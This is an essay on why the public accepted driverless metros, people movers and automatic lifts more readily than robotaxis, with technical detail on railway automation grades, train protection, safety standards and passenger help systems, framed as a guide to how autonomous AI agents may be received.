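# Why the public accepted some driverless systems, and what that predicts for autonomous AI

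## What unattended operation means, and what counts as acceptance

Unattended operation means that a machine carries out its task with no human present who could take over, though people may still supervise it remotely. Small airport trains have worked this way since the early 1970s and metros since the early 1980s, mostly without much public argument. Taxis have done so in ordinary traffic since 2020, and the public still argues about them. AI systems now run software, send messages and make payments with nobody checking each step. The question is whether the public will treat them more like driverless metros or driverless taxis.

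Asking people in advance is a poor guide to whether they will accept a driverless system. *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe* (Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 519 European residents, only 7% of whom would choose a train with no staff aboard. Yet cities run more than 2,300 km of metro that way, and today's figure is probably closer to 3,300 km. The two facts are compatible, since a person may prefer to have an attendant and still board a train without one. But anyone forecasting from a poll like this would probably have predicted trouble for driverless metros that mostly did not come.

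### Grades, levels and kinds of machine

Railways rate automation on a scale from 0 to 4, called the grade of automation (GoA). The grade depends on who does four jobs. Grade 0 is plain manual driving, and the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* sets out who does each job in grades 1 to 4. The report comes from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), whose members include operators, authorities and manufacturers.

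| Grade | Starts the train | Stops the train | Closes the doors | Handles disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Automatic | Automatic | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Automatic | Automatic | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

The top two rows look identical because the difference between them lies outside the four jobs. At GoA1, a protection system applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or runs past a stop signal. The last cell of the table slightly overstates what automation can do, since no automatic system can deal with every fault. Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research body, instead defines GoA4 as operation with nobody aboard who can take control in an emergency or in degraded mode (reduced operation during a fault), so help has to come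 from a control centre or from staff who travel to the train.

A grade also describes how engineers designed a line, which isn't always how the operator staffs it. UITP counts a metro as fully automated if it can run without staff aboard, and treats the lack of a driver's cab as the distinguishing feature. Some operators put an employee on the train anyway, especially in the months after opening.

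The engineering body SAE International maintains a separate scale for road vehicles, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both while the driver constantly watches the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but may require the person at the wheel to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone ready to take over within its operating domain, the places and conditions in which its makers and regulators intend it to work. If it cannot continue, it has to reach a safe state by itself, such as by pulling over and stopping. Level 5 would extend this to anywhere a human could drive.

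Railway grades and road levels with the same number are only loosely comparable. The railway grade depends on which jobs the staff keep, while the road level depends on who must step in and where the system works. GoA3 and Level 3 have little in common, because the railway attendant may be halfway down the train helping a passenger, whereas the person in the Level 3 car has to be ready to drive. GoA4 and Level 4 are a closer match, but the railway grade doesn't need to specify an operating domain because the track already fixes where the train can go.

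An automated people mover, such as Tokyo's Yurikamome line, is a small driverless train on its own guideway. People movers are common at airports and in Japanese cities. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself on public roads with nobody at the wheel, which puts it at Level 4. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, such as running software, sending messages or moving money. Agents have no scale as settled as the railway's, and no cab that a passer-by can see into. The nearest equivalent to an empty cab is an action that takes effect without a person looking at it first.

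### From the airport shuttle to the robotaxi

- **1971:** Tampa's airport in Florida opened the first airport people mover.
- **1981:** Metro automation began, with Kobe in Japan among the pioneers.
- **2009 and 2012:** Nuremberg and then Paris, on its Line 1, completed conversions of existing metro lines to driverless running.
- **March 2018:** Shanghai's Pujiang Line took the world's driverless metros past 1,000 km.
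- **October 2020:** Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix.
- **October 2023:** California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.
- **September 2026:** Waymo began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Tampa got its robotaxis 55 years after its airport train.
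- **October 2026:** Sydney opened the last stage of a driverless route that now runs for 66 km, as Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026) records.
- **November 2026:** California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides across the United States, as reported by Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

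Driverless metros were already running in 2000, but most of the network has been added since. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) puts the GoA4 network at 205 km in 2000 and 2,279 km at the end of 2023, when 60 cities had at least one such line and the lines made up 11% of the world's metro length. The network grew by 75% between 2020 and 2023. Two thirds of it is in Asia and the Pacific.

China has since pushed the total up again. *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (毛 and 包, 2026), a report for the country's state news agency, cites the Chinese metro association's count of 1,925 km of urban rail running at GoA4 on 30 June 2026. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, the international arm of the Paris transport operator, gives regional figures that add up to about 1,375 km outside China. The combined total is roughly 3,300 km, though the two counts have different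 dates and perhaps different rules.

The measured length of driverless metro lines depends heavily on the counting rules. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* cites a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger that found 1,686 km at the end of 2023, a quarter less than UITP's own brief for the same year. The larger count includes monorails and some people movers, provided that a train has at least two cars and room for 100 passengers. It excludes smaller airport shuttles. UITP's 2018 map of automated metros includes the Detroit People Mover.

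UITP's forecasts for automated metros have been both too low and too high. International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025* reported a forecast that the network passed two years early. In its 2018 report, UITP then predicted that the network would triple by 2023, but it slightly more than doubled.

Most of this growth came from new lines. In its 2018 report, UITP expected conversions of existing lines to account for less than 7% of growth over the following decade. So the typical passenger on a driverless metro rides a line that never had drivers. That may have made acceptance easier. It is also one reason not to treat the 3,300 km total as a measure of public enthusiasm, since it measures what authorities chose to build.

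### Opinion, use and permission

Borsci's team measured acceptability, which is what people say about a system before using it. Acceptance means that once a system exists, people use it, tolerate it, and let it keep its permission to operate. Researchers can look for evidence in stated opinion, actual use, or the decisions of the authorities that grant permission, and any two of these can conflict.

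Many US drivers say they are afraid of self-driving vehicles, yet robotaxi use is growing in California. Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports a 2025 survey by the motorists' association AAA in which 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle and six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one. Kelley Blue Book notes that 53% in the same survey said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier and the most in any month so far. Ridership can grow despite widespread reluctance because a small share of the population can account for many rides. Batur and Pendyala drew on a survey of 8,567 US adults in early 2026, in which about one in fourteen had ever ridden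 in a self-driving car.

Opinion and permission can move in opposite directions. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that US drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over that period and more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains. In those same years, robotaxi service expanded from a single suburban area to several large cities.

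Use of driverless cars and official permission for them moved in opposite directions in California this autumn. Weeks after Waymo's record month, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company's cars off the freeways, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Permission can also differ between agencies in the same state. In August, another California agency had approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties.

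Of these measures, permission probably deserves the most weight, because a service ends when it loses permission. Bystanders, people exposed to a system's risks without having chosen to use it, can also have some effect on permission, whereas ride counts leave them out. But officials can grant permission without the public's agreement, or withdraw it when most people don't mind the service. Polls are useful as an early warning, but their wording matters because discomfort with a system is different from a judgment about its safety. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found most Londoners uncomfortable with such cars even though they tended to think the cars would one day be as safe as those with human drivers.

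Ridership is also an imperfect measure of acceptance, because people may ride a driverless system without having accepted it. Some don't notice that there is no driver. On an ordinary metro the driver sits behind a door at the front, so a passenger in the fourth car would have to go and look to find out whether anyone was there. In a robotaxi, the rider and everyone on the pavement can see the empty seat. RATP Dev describes the absence of a driver as no longer a central question in many parts of the world. That may be right, but the company makes money operating driverless lines, and its study relies on interviews with people in and around the industry rather than passengers.

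UITP's *Explore Public Transport Data from 53 Cities Worldwide* lists five cities where the whole metro system is automated: Doha, Vancouver, Copenhagen, Dubai and Sydney. A Copenhagen commuter who dislikes driverless trains can cycle or take a bus, but cannot switch to a metro with a driver. Someone who orders a robotaxi could usually have ordered an ordinary cab. A robotaxi ride is therefore better evidence of preference than a metro ride, even though driverless metros cause less political controversy.

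### What a few cases can prove

A researcher can't tell from successful systems alone which features led the public to accept them. The metros in Copenhagen, Dubai and Vancouver each have their own track and a staffed control centre, but each city also has an airport, so a feature common to all three didn't necessarily matter. The researcher also needs to check whether the supposed cause was missing from systems that the public or its regulators restricted or rejected.

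A condition for acceptance is necessary if no system is accepted without it, and sufficient if every system that has it is accepted. An accepted system that lacks a condition shows that the condition isn't necessary. UITP found in 2018 that 77% of stations on automated metro lines had platform screen doors, the barriers that open only when a train has stopped. The other stations also belonged to accepted systems, so the doors may help but can't be strictly necessary. A condition isn't sufficient if a system that has it still fails, or at least suffers a setback. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard calls the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data, but it still lost freeway service in the next quarter. An improving collision rate is therefore not sufficient, though it may still be necessary, since a system with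 a worsening record would hardly have done better.

The larger difficulty is that there are few cases and many possible causes. At least six conditions plausibly matter: a limited task, visible help, experience of use, evidence of safety, the handling of accidents, and a settlement over jobs and local control. If each is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and metros, people movers and robotaxis cover only a few of them. The conditions also tend to occur together. A metro typically has its own track, staff at its stations and decades of operation behind it, so simply comparing metros with robotaxis cannot show which of these led the public to accept metros.

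Comparisons that hold most conditions constant deserve more weight than the broad contrast between rail and road. When Paris converted Line 1 to driverless trains, the city and the route stayed the same, so any change in passengers' behaviour is easier to trace to the missing driver. California's order allows a similar comparison. The same company kept its permission on city streets but lost it on freeways, which suggests that the objection was to how the cars behaved on freeways, in this case around construction zones, rather than to empty driver's seats in general.

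Even good pairs are subject to selection bias. Authorities choose where to propose driverless systems, and some have presumably avoided places where they expected opposition. Plans rejected in committee add no kilometres to the totals and often leave little record, so the visible cases probably make acceptance look easier than it was. Experience of use, one of the six candidates, is partly a result of acceptance as well as a cause, because people can only get used to a system that someone has already allowed to run.

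## How a separate track makes driverless trains safe to leave alone

Authorities first allowed unattended operation where the machine had very little to do. The track steers a metro train, so the control system only has to set its speed and stopping point. Railway Technical's *Automatic Train Control* calls a train "an ideal system for automation" partly for this reason, and partly because engineers can predict how it will accelerate and brake. A separate track also keeps nearly everyone else out of the train's way. That probably improves safety more than not having to steer, since much of the difficulty of driving comes from other people.

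### Driving, protection and supervision

Automatic train operation starts the train, keeps it within the speed limits and stops it at the right place on the platform. Automatic train protection constantly compares the train's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop in time. If the train goes faster than that, the protection system applies the brakes, whatever automatic train operation is doing. Automatic train supervision covers the whole line from a control centre, where staff and software set routes and keep trains to the timetable.

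Mizuma's *Measures for Ensuring the Safety and Security of Automated Operation* describes how Japanese railways rely on this division. If the driving system breaks down or runs out of control, the protection system still stops the train. The driving software can therefore contain faults without making the line dangerous, and engineers in many countries build it to a lower safety standard than the protection system. In Japan the two often share a computer, so designers tend to aim for the higher standard in both. Supervision matters even less for preventing collisions. *An Assessment of the Business Case for Communications-Based Train Control* (Rumsey, Colangelo and colleagues, 2013) classes it as "non-vital", the railway term for functions that safety doesn't depend on. A controller who picks the wrong route should cause only a delay.

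Drivers had lost much of their role in preventing collisions well before trains became driverless. Mizuma shows that even on a manually driven metro, the signalling secures the route and the distance between trains. Removing the driver from a GoA2 line therefore doesn't change how the line keeps its trains apart, but a machine or another person must then monitor the track.

### Positions and permissions

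Older signalling divides the track into fixed sections, called blocks, and allows only one train at a time into each. Most driverless metros instead use communications-based train control, in which trains report their positions and trackside computers tell each one how far it may go. That limit moves forward as the train ahead moves, so trains can run closer together than fixed blocks would allow. UITP found that 72% of the driverless network, by length, used this system at the end of 2018.

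Neglia, Alouf and colleagues (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of Train Moving-Block Control*, described a metro system made by Alstom, the French train manufacturer, in which the exchange goes like this:

1. The train works out its position and, every 0.675 seconds, produces a report and starts a timer.
2. Two separate radio links, one at each end of the train, carry copies of the report to a zone controller, which handles all the trains in its area.
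3. The zone controller takes whichever copy arrives first, calculates the furthest point the train may reach and sends that limit back over both links.
4. A valid reply to that report, or to a later one, cancels the timer.
5. If the timer runs out first, the train makes an emergency stop.

A message takes roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to make a round trip, and the radio accounts for little of that. Several processors at each end do the same calculation in parallel and vote on the answer. They have to work in step, so messages spend most of their time waiting for the next step to begin.

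Permission to move expires within seconds, so a train with a broken radio stops. But a train will also sometimes stop unnecessarily. Neglia's team gives 5% as a typical chance of losing a single message. Each message is sent twice, so both copies are lost 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. An exchange needs both a report and a reply, so about 0.5% of exchanges fail. If the timer allows four exchanges and losses are independent, all four fail with a probability of 0.005⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is about one false emergency stop per train every 300,000 hours of running. The real rate is higher, because losses cluster when a train switches from one trackside transmitter to the next. Operators write limits on false stops into contracts, because a false stop can force the trains behind to brake too, and passengers stuck in a tunnel may decide to climb out.

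### The gap between trains

The distance a train needs in order to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the rate of braking. Take a train at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) with a delay of 2 seconds. Rail Engineer's *Demystifying the safe braking model* gives 0.8 m/s² as a typical rate for ordinary braking. The train covers 44 m before the brakes take hold and another 309 m while slowing down, about 350 m in all.

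The protection system therefore has to keep at least 350 m clear between this train and the one ahead. It treats the train ahead as a stationary obstacle, ignoring the distance that train would cover while braking. The required gap falls to about 100 m at 40 km/h. On open-air sections with slippery rails, operators may halve the ordinary braking rate to 0.4 m/s², which increases the gap needed at 80 km/h to about 660 m.

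A train at 80 km/h covers 350 m in 16 seconds, but trains can't run 16 seconds apart, because they have length and stop at stations. Vancouver's SkyTrain, an early driverless metro, has a design interval of 60 seconds between trains, according to Rumsey and colleagues.

In practice, engineers make more pessimistic assumptions than this. They assume that a fault makes the train accelerate at full power at the worst moment, and they add the time the protection system needs to detect this, cut the power and build up braking force. They also assume that some of the brakes have failed, and that the train is as far forward, and the train ahead as far back, as errors in measuring position allow. On some lines they allow for the train ahead starting to move backwards. According to Rail Engineer, they repeat the calculation every 2 to 10 m along the line. At 2 m spacing, a 10 km line has 5,000 calculation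 points in each direction, and engineers may need to repeat the calculation at each point for a range of speeds.

That is only practical because the line is finite and its gradients stay the same. No driver could do the job by eye, since few metro tunnels give a clear view for 350 m. A car at the same speed, braking at around 7 m/s² on a dry road after the same delay, needs only about 80 m. Car drivers can usually stop within the distance they can see. Because train drivers often can't, railways had to develop control by permission long before anyone proposed driverless trains.

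### When the equipment fails

Fail-safe design means that if a safety-critical part breaks, the system ends up in a safe state. On a railway, that nearly always means stopping the train. Stopping is safe because the control system doesn't authorize the next train to enter the occupied track.

EN 50129 is the European standard for railway signalling electronics. The 2018 edition, which the Dutch standards body NEN (2018) publishes in the Netherlands, accepts three ways of achieving this for the most critical functions:

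- **Composite:** at least two independent units do the same job, and the train may proceed only if enough of them agree.
- **Reactive:** one unit does the job while an independent check looks for dangerous faults and quickly forces a safe state.
- **Inherent:** the unit has no credible way of failing dangerously. A brake that comes on when its air pipe leaks is close to this.

A second unit helps much less if nobody notices when the first has failed. NEN's edition includes a worked example with two identical units, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours. If λ is the failure rate of one unit and T is the time needed to detect a fault and make it harmless, the pair fails dangerously at a rate of about 2λ²T. If T is one hour, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If T is 1,000 hours, as might happen if only routine maintenance would reveal the fault, the rate is around 10⁻⁵ per hour, only ten times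 better than with a single unit.

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. At SIL 4, the usual requirement for train protection, the tolerable rate of dangerous failure is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour for each function, or about one failure in 11,000 to 110,000 years of continuous running. Driving systems often need only SIL 2, which allows failure rates a hundred times higher. A new edition, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026 Railway Application* (2026), replaced the 2018 text in May. Its list of significant changes includes cybersecurity and testing but not these failure-rate limits.

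The numerical targets apply to random hardware faults. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate how often a design error or a software bug will cause a dangerous failure, so to earn the level, a system must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers work, including independence between development teams.

Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, examined whether SIL 4 equipment performs as well as the standard expects. Published figures covered about 710 million hours of operation, with no known accident caused by the equipment. Assuming one accident, to be cautious, gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. But most dangerous failures don't lead to accidents, because there is usually no other train in the way. In Britain, trains had passed red signals in potentially dangerous circumstances about 500 times for every resulting accident. Using a similar ratio, Short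 could only show that dangerous failures were rarer than about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the SIL 2 band.

This estimate leaves out a lot of equipment, including everything on metros. After adding a conservative guess for some of the missing hours, Short arrived at 10⁻⁸, on the edge of the SIL 4 band. So the record is good evidence that accidents from this cause are rare, but much weaker evidence that the equipment meets its target.

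Fail-safe systems can also fail dangerously. In June 2009 a track circuit on the Washington Metro, a device that detects trains electrically through the rails, stopped detecting a train. The automatic control system no longer registered that train, and another ran into it, killing nine people. Both trains had operators aboard. Rumsey and colleagues point out that some danger remains even after a successful stop. Stranded passengers may walk onto the track, and staff who move trains while the protection system is down must rely on procedures alone.

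### At least as safe as before

Some countries also compare a new system with existing ones. In France, article 3 of a 2017 decree requires the overall safety of any new guided transport system, or any modified part of an existing one, to at least match the existing level. French engineers call this the GAME principle. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), from the state agency for guided transport, STRMTG, explains how to demonstrate compliance. The article covers passengers, staff and third parties such as bystanders, according to an STRMTG presentation of the rules. Because the test is of overall safety, designers can presumably introduce a new hazard if they remove a bigger one.

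Japan similarly aims to make driverless lines as safe as its railways are now, according to Mizuma, who puts the general criterion at 10⁻¹² per hour. Operating experience could not confirm a figure that low, since 10,000 trains running without a break would produce one event about every 11,000 years. The figure comes from a combined analysis of several layers of protection, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that those layers don't fail together.

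France has extended its GAME principle to automated road transport. STRMTG's *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)* sets out the method and has a technical companion, *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025). The principle is easier to apply to a metro, where the obvious comparison is a similar line with drivers, than to a robotaxi, where people can reasonably disagree about which human drivers to compare it with.

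### Doors, fences and sensors

Once signalling keeps trains apart, much of the driver's remaining job is to watch the track ahead. Tunnels, viaducts and fences make this less necessary between stations. Platforms are the weak point because crowds stand within a step of the track.

When Paris Line 1 still had drivers, people on the track or in the tunnels, together with passengers blocking the train doors, caused 72% of its delays, according to *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (Churchill, 2012). Churchill managed the line's automation for the Paris operator, RATP, which fitted half-height platform doors to every station. With the doors in place, the control system doesn't need to recognise a person on the track, because people can hardly get there.

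RATP finished installing the doors in April 2011, and the first driverless trains carried passengers that November. Passengers therefore got the most visible safety improvement while the trains still had drivers. This slightly weakens Line 1 as a test of how people react to losing the driver, because the line had only recently become safer and more reliable.

The platform doors created a new hazard at curved stations, where a passenger could get trapped between the closed doors and the train, or fall into the gap. Churchill notes that on a conventional line, the driver watches for both risks. In place of the driver, RATP had to install a step with rubber teeth below the platform edge, a bar on the track side that opens the platform doors in an emergency, and laser sensors for the widest gaps at Bastille.

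Nuremberg runs driverless trains without platform doors. According to the trade publication Railway Technology, installing doors would have disrupted the service, and drivers of the manually operated trains that shared the track would have struggled to line up with them. Instead, sensors detect an obstruction on the track at the platform, trigger an emergency stop and alert the control centre, where staff can check the cameras. This detection task is much simpler than a robotaxi's, because the train should stop for almost anything on the track. Even so, UITP counted platform doors at 87% of the driverless-line stations built in the decade to 2018.

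Enclosure makes some emergencies harder to deal with. When Fukuoka, in Japan, planned to run a subway line without drivers, engineers compared how each type of operation would handle 19 hazards. They judged trains with an attendant acceptable on every hazard, but were unsure how trains with no staff aboard would handle a fire on the train, a fire in the tunnel or a person being hit by a train. The line opened in 2005 with attendants. It also has equipment that the city's conventional subway trains lack, such as a derailment detector and a function that takes a train through a burning station without stopping.

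### Short, closed routes came first

The first people movers avoided many of these difficulties. Tampa's airport train shuttled a few hundred metres between the main terminal and the gates. Morgantown, West Virginia, followed in 1975 with small cars that ran a few kilometres along a guideway between the town centre and the university's campuses. Kobe's Port Liner opened in 1981 on an elevated track to an artificial island, and Osaka's New Tram opened the same year.

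Japan had begun even more cautiously. In 1976 Sapporo automated the movement of subway trains inside a depot, with no passengers involved. In Mizuma's list of Japanese lines, rubber-tyred trains on elevated tracks went straight to unattended operation, and all six of those lines have platform doors. Subways kept drivers, partly so that someone could lead passengers out of a tunnel. Linimo, a magnetic levitation line near Nagoya, opened in 2005 with staff aboard in the tunnel section and unattended operation outside it.

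Elsewhere, many driverless trains moved underground. According to UITP, 60% of the stations that opened on driverless lines in the decade to 2018 were underground. The tracks stayed enclosed as the routes became longer, busier and harder to evacuate.

### The open street

A street has no equivalent of the movement permission, because no computer beside the road can guarantee that the next 80 m will stay empty. Pedestrians, cyclists and most drivers don't report their positions, so a robotaxi has to detect whoever is there and predict what they will do next. Fukuoka's engineers listed their hazards in a table of 19 rows, but nobody could write a complete table for a street, where a mattress may fall off a lorry or a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. Each such event is rare, but a large fleet will encounter rare events often.

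Stopping a robotaxi is also less safe than stopping a train. Signalling keeps the train behind from hitting a stopped train. A robotaxi that stops in a live lane depends on other drivers to notice it, and it may block an ambulance.

Robotaxi companies can't close the street, so they limit which streets their cars use and when. They map an area in advance, recording lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, and keep the cars inside it. They can suspend service in weather that interferes with the sensors or makes roads slippery. They also choose which types of road the cars use, which largely determines how fast the cars travel. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs nearly seven times as much room to brake from 65 mph as from 25 mph.

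In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed Cruise's driverless cars to operate commercially only on designated streets in San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, and in nothing worse than light rain or fog. Restrictions like these keep the cars away from unfamiliar roads and many of the worst conditions, but the cars still share the streets with other people. A track is also a firmer limit, because a train physically cannot leave it, whereas heavy fog can roll in halfway through a taxi ride.

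### Does enclosure explain acceptance?

Enclosure doesn't seem to reassure people much in advance. Very few of the Europeans surveyed by Borsci's team would choose a train with no staff aboard, though they presumably knew that trains run on tracks. Once a line is open, passengers may never think about the enclosure.

A separate track could explain acceptance by keeping accidents rare, which gives people few occasions to think about the missing driver. It doesn't prevent every accident. In 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama set off the wrong way and hit a buffer stop. A separate track also keeps most bystanders away, so someone who never takes the metro runs almost no risk from it and has little reason to campaign against it. Robotaxis, by contrast, expose anyone who walks down a street in San Francisco to some risk.

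The metro record alone can't show whether public acceptance depends on enclosure. UITP defines a metro as running on an exclusive right-of-way, so its count could never have included an accepted driverless train on an open street. Robotaxis are a better test. Their growth in California shows that a driverless service can attract riders and keep its permission to operate on city streets without enclosure. But no robotaxi company has operated on a large scale with as little controversy as driverless metros.

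If people accept driverless trains mainly because a separate track prevents accidents, a robotaxi fleet could earn similar tolerance with a low enough collision rate. But if the main reason is that the track keeps bystanders out of danger, even a very low rate might not be enough, because people on the pavement would still bear a risk they hadn't chosen.

California's freeway ban on Waymo is some evidence for the first explanation, because a freeway is the most enclosed kind of road, with no crossings and hardly any bystanders. It is one decision by one regulator, so it shouldn't count for too much. The trouble came from construction zones. A metro's control centre enters work zones and temporary speed limits into the same system that controls the trains, whereas a road crew can move freeway lanes overnight without the robotaxi company having any say.

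## What passengers can see and use when something goes wrong

A separate track makes collisions rare, but it does little to help a passenger who faints, smells smoke or feels threatened by someone in the next seat. On an ordinary train or in a taxi, that passenger could turn to the driver. Passengers in driverless machines need another way to get help. Lift manufacturers faced this problem long before anyone built a driverless train.

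### The lift without an operator

*Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a US public radio piece by Henn, tells the popular version of the story. Early lifts had operators, who lined the car up with each floor by hand and worked the doors. Automatic lifts existed by 1900, but people walked in, saw no operator and walked out. In 1945 New York's lift operators went on strike, and building owners demanded a change. To reassure riders, the industry ran advertisements showing children and grandmothers riding alone. In the lift, a recorded voice explained that it was automatic and asked riders to choose a floor. A big red button stopped the car, and the voice then asked the rider to release the button or, in a real emergency, use the telephone. Automatic lifts became ordinary about 50 years after their invention.

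In the broadcast, Lee Gray, who wrote a history of the passenger lift, confirms that riders were nervous and that the advertisements and recorded voice were used. The claims that the strike changed owners' minds and that the new features won riders over come from Henn's narration. Gray may agree with them, but other evidence suggests that the strike was less decisive than Henn claims.

Lift operators had struck before without losing their jobs to machines. *SKYSCRAPER STRIKE ENDS* (1934), a newspaper report, describes a New York strike that the union won. The 1945 strike looks less dramatic in the Timaru Herald's *LIFT WORKERS’ STRIKE* (1945), a report from its fifth day, than in Henn's account. According to the report, both sides had just accepted arbitration, and the mayor put the cost so far at millions of dollars. Henn puts the lost taxes alone at $100 million.

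The timing is a bigger problem, because New York still had many operators years after the strike. Real Time 1960s (1963) carries a press report in which the president of the operators' union counted 35,000 in the city in 1950, five years after the strike, and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of about a tenth each year. Wages and better control systems may have mattered as much as the strike or the soothing voice. A simple push-button lift that answers one call at a time suits a small apartment house but can't handle the morning rush in a skyscraper. So some of the 50-year delay was probably due to the technology rather than to fear.

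By 1963 some riders were also worried about crime in automatic lifts. The same press report describes young women who refused to board an empty lift and waited until half a dozen other people were inside. Operators had served as witnesses, although this was not listed as part of their job. No police figures showed that automatic lifts had increased crime, but some newer buildings had put television cameras in the cars.

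### When a passenger raises the alarm

The stop button and telephone have a rough equivalent on driverless metros. Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1* describes what happens there when a passenger operates the alarm:

1. The picture from that car's camera automatically appears in the control room.
2. A controller can speak to the train over its loudspeakers.
3. The train continues to the next station, unless it has already stopped.
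4. If the train has broken down, staff travel to it.

The third step may surprise the person who raised the alarm, since the red button in a lift stops the car at once. But stopping a train between stations would rarely help. A passenger having a heart attack needs paramedics, who can reach a platform much faster than the middle of a tunnel, and a passenger facing an attacker needs to be able to get off the train. Stations on Line 1 are close together, so the next one is usually only a minute or two away. It is important that the controller speaks to the passenger, because someone who expects the train to stop could easily conclude that nobody has noticed the alarm.

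Line 1 uses separate radio systems for train control, video and voice, so the controller may still be able to talk to passengers if the video fails.

The Paris operator RATP created roving teams to deal with stalled trains, initially as a short-term measure. It stationed one team every four or five stations, so a line with 25 stations has five or six teams, and one is usually within two or three stations of any train. The teams deal with both technical faults and passengers in difficulty.

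Drivers had done many small jobs besides driving. Researchers who interviewed and observed metro drivers in Helsinki identified 19 of these "hidden" tasks, such as making announcements and fixing minor faults. On a line like Paris Line 1, other people or equipment now do them:

| What the driver used to do | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|
| Make announcements | Controllers, over the loudspeakers |
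| Calm a frightened passenger | Controllers by voice, then staff in person |
| Lead passengers out of a stalled train | Roving teams |
| Fix small faults | Roving teams |
| Tell the control room what is happening aboard | Cameras in every car |
| Watch for people on the track | Mostly platform doors, which keep them off it |

A controller can see into every car, which a driver at the front never could. But the controller can't give first aid or step between people who are fighting, and a roving team may take several minutes to arrive. RATP offered Line 1's drivers retraining for jobs in the control centre and stations, so some passengers in trouble may now get help from a former driver.

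### Visible staff and empty cabs

People who imagine a train with no staff aboard tend to think about emergencies. Borsci and colleagues summarise interviews, published in 2023, that Lemonnier's team held with 30 people in France. The interviewees associated such trains with feeling abandoned and vulnerable, particularly if they felt unsafe or someone fell ill. Remote staff didn't reassure them much, because they suspected a distant supervisor would be less engaged, busy with several trains, or unable to understand what was going on.

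Arzer's team found something similar in a 2024 study of Dutch focus groups, where participants worked on solutions to the problems they expected. On-board staff ranked near the top in every session. Some people do accept remote communication in place of staff, and in the 2025 European survey they were also more likely to support driverless trains.

The French interviewees were talking about trains in general and often compared them with the driverless metros they knew. Being alone on a rural train 20 minutes from the next station is presumably more worrying than being alone on a metro under central Paris. Their suspicions about remote staff are reasonable in either case, and an operator could answer them with facts, such as how many trains each controller covers.

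Researchers asked in two surveys whether a driverless train should still have a driver's cab. In the better-known one, published in 2015, 93% of women and 72% of men said it should. But the sample was 50 students and professors at a rail summer school, three quarters of them under 30. Only 14 were women, 13 of whom wanted a cab. Even if men and women in general were equally likely to want one, women would be ahead by at least this much in about one in nine samples this small. Most respondents also said they weren't worried about using a driverless train, so wanting a cab wasn't necessarily a sign of fear.

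A survey of 219 people in Sydney, published in 2017, is stronger evidence. The researchers surveyed people in 2016, three years before the city's first driverless line opened, and reported that more than 60% of both train users and non-users wanted a driver's cab. They also reported that 14% of train users were against a cab and 32% were unsure, which leaves only 54% in favor, but that is still a majority. Large majorities of both groups also considered a driver important, so people who asked for a cab may have really wanted a driver.

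Neither survey tested whether an empty cab makes anyone more willing to board. Most driverless metros have no cab and passengers ride them anyway, so a cab isn't necessary for acceptance. Budapest and Shanghai instead put employees on board who could act in an emergency. Budapest's Line 4 carried an attendant for its first year, and Shanghai's Line 10 ran with a driver in the cab.

### Calling for help from a robotaxi

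Robotaxi riders have a call button too. Waymo puts it on the rear screen. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, puts one above the passenger, one on the screen and one in the app, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Tesla's remote staff can talk to riders through the car.

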